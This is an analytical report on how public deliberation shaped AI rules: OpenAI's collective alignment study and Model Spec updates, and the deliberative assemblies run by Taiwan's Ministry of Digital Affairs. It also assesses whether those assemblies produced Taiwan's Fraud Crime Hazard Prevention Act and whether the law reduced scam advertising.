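OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes this study, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four possible AI responses to sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes,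 adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated the guidelines on political content, among others.

Public input changed OpenAI's rules in this case, whereas Recursive Public had no means of changing them. But the study kept very little of the vTaiwan process. Participants worked alone, without meeting or voting on each other's ideas. Researchers and language models drafted the changes, OpenAI's staff decided on them, and nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

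*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later published the roughly 15,000 criteria that participants had rated or written for judging the responses. One version keeps criteria that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, favouring those with the highest average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. Polis ranks statements by their support across opinion groups rather than by average ratings.

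OpenAI still controls the Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company credits many changes to public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", but does not say which effort led to which change.

No change that OpenAI has announced can be traced to Recursive Public. The Taiwanese participants wanted users to be able to switch between versions of an answer, and the Model Spec similarly has many defaults that users can override. But OpenAI explains these as a way to give users and developers freedom within safety limits, an idea it could easily have reached independently. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values and added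 a default on following social norms. This is relevant to the deep-dive question, but the company presented it as part of a wider effort to help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), OpenAI is again asking the public where they disagree.

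## The ministry's own deliberations on AI

moda began its own deliberations on AI in the same month that OpenAI announced its grants. On 25 May 2023 it became a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project, which Divya Siddarth, formerly of Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, formerly of Google DeepMind, had launched the year before. The organisation uses the name "alignment assembly" for a public deliberation meant to guide how people develop or govern AI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) planned to hold such assemblies in Taiwan, and expected them to inform policymakers while the cabinet was drafting the AI Basic Act.

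### The workshops of 2023

The first two deliberations were workshops in Taipei on 26 August and Tainan on 2 September, which National Chengchi University ran for the Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda). They grew out of the Ideathon, a contest for ideas that most participants had entered. The ministry's *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, a draft of the web page on the results, describes both workshops.

The work started on Polis, where 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements about generative AI by 1 August. Of those who voted on each statement, 95% agreed that AI-generated content should name its sources and 92% agreed that civil servants who use AI at work need training. Voters split almost evenly on whether people could trust the government's own use of AI, with 36% agreeing and 35% disagreeing, though only 48 people voted on that statement. The AI Objectives Institute used the same data for a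 Talk to the City report, which grouped the opinions by subject.

The university used the points of disagreement to choose six topics for the workshops: the government's own use of AI, regulation, recognising false information, open data, intellectual property, and education. Team members opened each workshop with a short play in which a designer enters an AI-generated picture in a contest and a pupil's image-editing software is used to humiliate a classmate. Participants then split up by topic and discussed the effects of AI in the first round and possible laws, programmes and contest rules in the second.

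Most groups in Taipei wanted AI-generated work to be traceable to its sources, but a few saw no need. Participants also asked whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI saves. Those in Tainan recommended a compulsory identifying mark on AI-generated work and better teaching of how to judge information.

The workshops were also meant to help revise the Ideathon's entry rules. Most Taipei groups saw no need for a separate category for AI-assisted entries, as long as entrants disclosed how they had used AI. On Polis, however, 66% of the 48 people who voted on the question had wanted a separate award.

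The organisers acknowledged that more than 60% of the 95 participants worked in digital technology or design, about 87% were under 50, and some knew little about the topic of their table. They suggested that an event meant to represent society should choose its participants by systematic sampling. They also warned that nobody could guarantee that the event would affect policy, because that depended on the responsible officials.

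### The deliberative poll of March 2024

moda came closer to this in its online assembly of 23 March 2024. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab as a deliberative poll, a method that surveys a group before and after it has read, discussed and questioned experts. The university had already used the method in 2021 for net-zero emissions and in 2022 for responsible AI, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, dates both events a year later.

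In a deliberative poll, unlike in vTaiwan, the organisers write the proposals in advance and participants rate them privately. The organisers want to learn what a cross-section of the public would think after considering the subject, so participants do not have to reach agreement.

The subject was how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", roughly the accuracy and reliability of what people see online. Preparation began on 6 February, when seven experts met and advised on the reading material. moda then used 111, the government's official sender number, to send 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers, and received 1,760 valid replies (0.9%). The organisers selected people from these respondents to match the population by gender, age and region. They recruited about 50 digital professionals separately, through companies and social networks, so not every participant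 came from the random texts.

On the day, 447 people attended both sessions, in 44 online groups of about ten. Twelve groups consisted of people who worked in digital fields. Participants had a booklet with arguments for and against each proposal, and watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each. Stanford's software ran the discussions without a human moderator in each group. It queued speakers, limited their time, encouraged quiet members to speak and produced a live transcript. Each group chose two questions for a panel of eight experts in fields such as computer science, law and linguistics. Participants then filled in the second survey, rating each proposal from 0 to 10, and moda counted scores of 6 or more as support.

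moda published the final figures and the changes, from which the earlier figures follow by subtraction:

| Proposal or question | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Large fines for platforms that harm information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
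| Suspension of offending AI systems until they are corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Disclosure of platforms' AI algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |
| Trust in moda | 59.0% | 68.2% | +9.2 |

The high support for regulation mostly predated the discussion, after which support fell for 14 of the 17 proposals that moda reports. The clearest increase was 2.6 points, to 89%, for making platforms detect AI-generated content. moda describes the general shift as a move towards caution. It does not explain why support fell sharply for disclosing algorithms, the only proposal on which discussion seems to have changed many minds.

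The first two rows also show that the assembly did not settle its opening question, whether to strengthen self-regulation or government supervision. More than 85% gave primary responsibility to the platforms and more than 85% gave it to the government, so at least 71% agreed with both. Liu reports the figure for platforms as support for stronger self-regulation, which is accurate but omits the equally strong support for the government's role.

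Participants became more aware of both AI's benefits and its harms. The share who saw a negative effect on daily life rose from 16.1% to 34.9%, while the share who saw a positive effect rose from 67.2% to 76.5%. Their average score on the knowledge test also rose by about half a question.

### How far the results can be trusted

The assembly was much closer to the general population than Recursive Public or the 2023 workshops, especially in age, with 29.4% of participants aged 60 or over. But fewer than one in a hundred people who got the text message replied, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most. About 88% of participants had higher education. The organisers wanted roughly half to need a computer or the internet at work, in line with national figures, but 92.7% did. moda weighted the answers by gender, age and region, which does not correct for either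 imbalance.

The analysis covers the 436 people who completed both surveys. In a group of this size, changes of one to three points may be due to chance. moda's report describes no control group of people who answered both surveys without attending, so it is impossible to tell how much of each change came from the discussion. This matters most for trust in moda, because people who had just spent an afternoon at its invitation may have wanted to be polite. A fall of 27.5 points is harder to explain by chance or politeness.

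### The AI companies and the evaluation center

On 17 April 2024 moda met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and presented the meeting as a prompt response to the public's concerns. The companies agreed that AI should be trustworthy, accurate and secure, and described measures they had introduced or were about to, such as SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated images. The most specific result, according to the ministry, was a preliminary agreement by Meta and OpenAI to submit language models to moda's AI evaluation center for testing.

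moda had opened the center on 6 December 2023, more than three months before the assembly, to test AI products and systems. Its ten test items drew on American, European and international standards. Two moda officials told a forum at Yale that the assembly's conclusions would go to the center, as they recorded in their trip report, 何 and 薛 (2024), in *出席耶魯大學(Yale University) AI治理論壇(Governing【with】AI)*. Participants later gave 87.9% support to adding tests of information integrity.

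It is not clear that the center added them. By the end of 2025 it had tested 90 products and models that companies submitted, and 77 open-source language models on its own initiative. The ministry's April 2026 report to parliament mentions tests based on Taiwan's university entrance exams and on Taiwanese values, but no tests of information integrity. The report also does not indicate whether Meta or OpenAI submitted a model.

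### Did the assembly produce the anti-fraud law?

The strongest claim for the assembly concerns the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which came into force on 31 July 2024. In *A Good Enough Ancestor*, testimony to Canada's Senate, Tang (2026) said that the government carried out a set of ideas that more than 85% of participants supported and the rest could live with. Tang named three: joint liability for platforms, identity checks on advertisers, and slower connections for foreign platforms that ignored the liability rules. Tang added that impersonation and deepfake advertisements were down by more than 90% throughout 2025.

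Under joint liability, a platform shares responsibility for a victim's loss. Tang has said elsewhere that, for example, if Facebook is told about a scam advertisement but leaves it up, and someone loses $1 million, Facebook owes that amount.

moda's own report on the assembly makes a weaker claim. It says the results "correspond" to a draft law that the cabinet had recently proposed, under which platforms could not publish fraudulent advertisements and would have to disclose deepfakes in them. None of the survey questions it reports concerned joint liability, identity checks on advertisers or slower connections. The closest were about fines, which 85.5% supported, and labels on AI-generated content, which 88.4% wanted platforms to add automatically. Tang's three measures may have come up in the group discussions, but then the figure of 85% cannot come from these survey results. The reported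 questions also did not ask opponents whether they could live with a measure.

In 2023, before the assembly, Taiwan ordered platforms to verify the identities of advertisers of financial products, according to a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents, published by Carrier Management (2025). Regulators extended the duty to all advertisers in 2024 because they were dissatisfied with Meta's progress. Reuters does not mention the assembly.

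The assembly may still have helped the government defend the law by showing that large majorities favoured firm action against platforms. The available evidence does not show that the assembly supplied the law's main provisions.

### Whether the law reduced fraud

The law put online advertising platforms under moda's supervision. *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules* (Shan, 2024) reported that operators can be fined up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000) if they fail to remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of the government's notice. That September, moda designated four foreign operators, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. The list now consists of Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok.

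Participants in the assembly had asked whether fines would be high enough to outweigh the profits from breaking the rules. Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement, and calculated that the total would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. The fines it paid were small, about $590,000 for four violations in 2025.

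moda told Reuters that the stricter rules had reduced investment scam advertisements by 96% and impersonation by 94%, which fits Tang's figure. By February 2026 it was reporting a fall of 99% for both. For investment scams, this compares the worst single week, with 77,484 advertisements, to a later average of 237 a week. Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the fall, though a drop of this size can't be explained by the choice of baseline alone. Both counts come from moda's own scanning system, and scammers may have learned to avoid it.

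In Meta's internal tests, the nearest thing to an outside check on moda's figures, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. The two results are compatible because Meta measured only the immediate effect of verification, while moda's figures also reflect its scanning, a public reporting site and a longer period. But Meta's result suggests that identity checks may not account for the whole fall. In an article carried by the Taipei Times (2025), a reporter who tried to buy scam advertisements as an experiment found that Meta's system did not allow them in Taiwan or Singapore.

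Part of the improvement came from moving the problem to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often to users elsewhere. According to one internal document, the harm would move with the advertisements.

The number of victims may also not fall as much as the number of scam advertisements, since criminals can reach people by telephone or private message. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, counted a record of more than 20,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2023 and still considered the situation worrying in May 2024. That count is a baseline for judging the law, but neither moda's figures nor Meta's measure how many people lost money afterwards.

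vTaiwan's volunteers, as People Powered reported, were worried about a different cost, the law's effect on human rights. Participants in moda's assembly had raised a related concern, asking how the government could judge whether content was true without suppressing free speech. The law reaches well beyond advertising. Under the amended text of January 2026, police may give banks the identities of suspected fraud victims, and banks may suspend accounts with suspicious activity. These powers may protect people who are about to lose their savings, but they also expose the financial affairs of people who have done nothing wrong.

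### moda since Tang

Tang left moda in May 2024, two months before parliament passed the law. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, its deputy minister, Lin Yi-jing, presented a policy in August called the "Three Arrows of Digital Development", with fraud prevention as the first arrow. Huang Yen-nun was minister in June 2025, when TVBS News reported on the new rules for platforms. Lin had succeeded Huang by April 2026.

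moda's four priorities for 2026 are the AI industry, cybersecurity, fraud prevention and digital government. It still supports civic technology, which its report to parliament places under international cooperation. One programme pairs local governments with volunteer teams to build digital services, and has worked on eight local problems so far. In 2025 these included early treatment for children with developmental difficulties and the paperwork of fire departments. For 2026 moda chose disaster prevention as the main theme.

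Parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025. Since then, moda has been revising a draft framework for classifying AI risks, which other ministries will use to write their own rules, and says it has consulted experts and industry on the draft. Parliament also asked for assessments of how AI affects children, human rights and gender equality, and moda consulted specialists and the responsible ministries on these. The ministry does not mention consulting randomly selected citizens in either case, although the 2023 partnership had linked public deliberation to this law.

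After the March 2024 assembly, moda said it would continue to organise similar events. Its April 2026 report describes no further citizens' assembly on AI and no plan for one that year.
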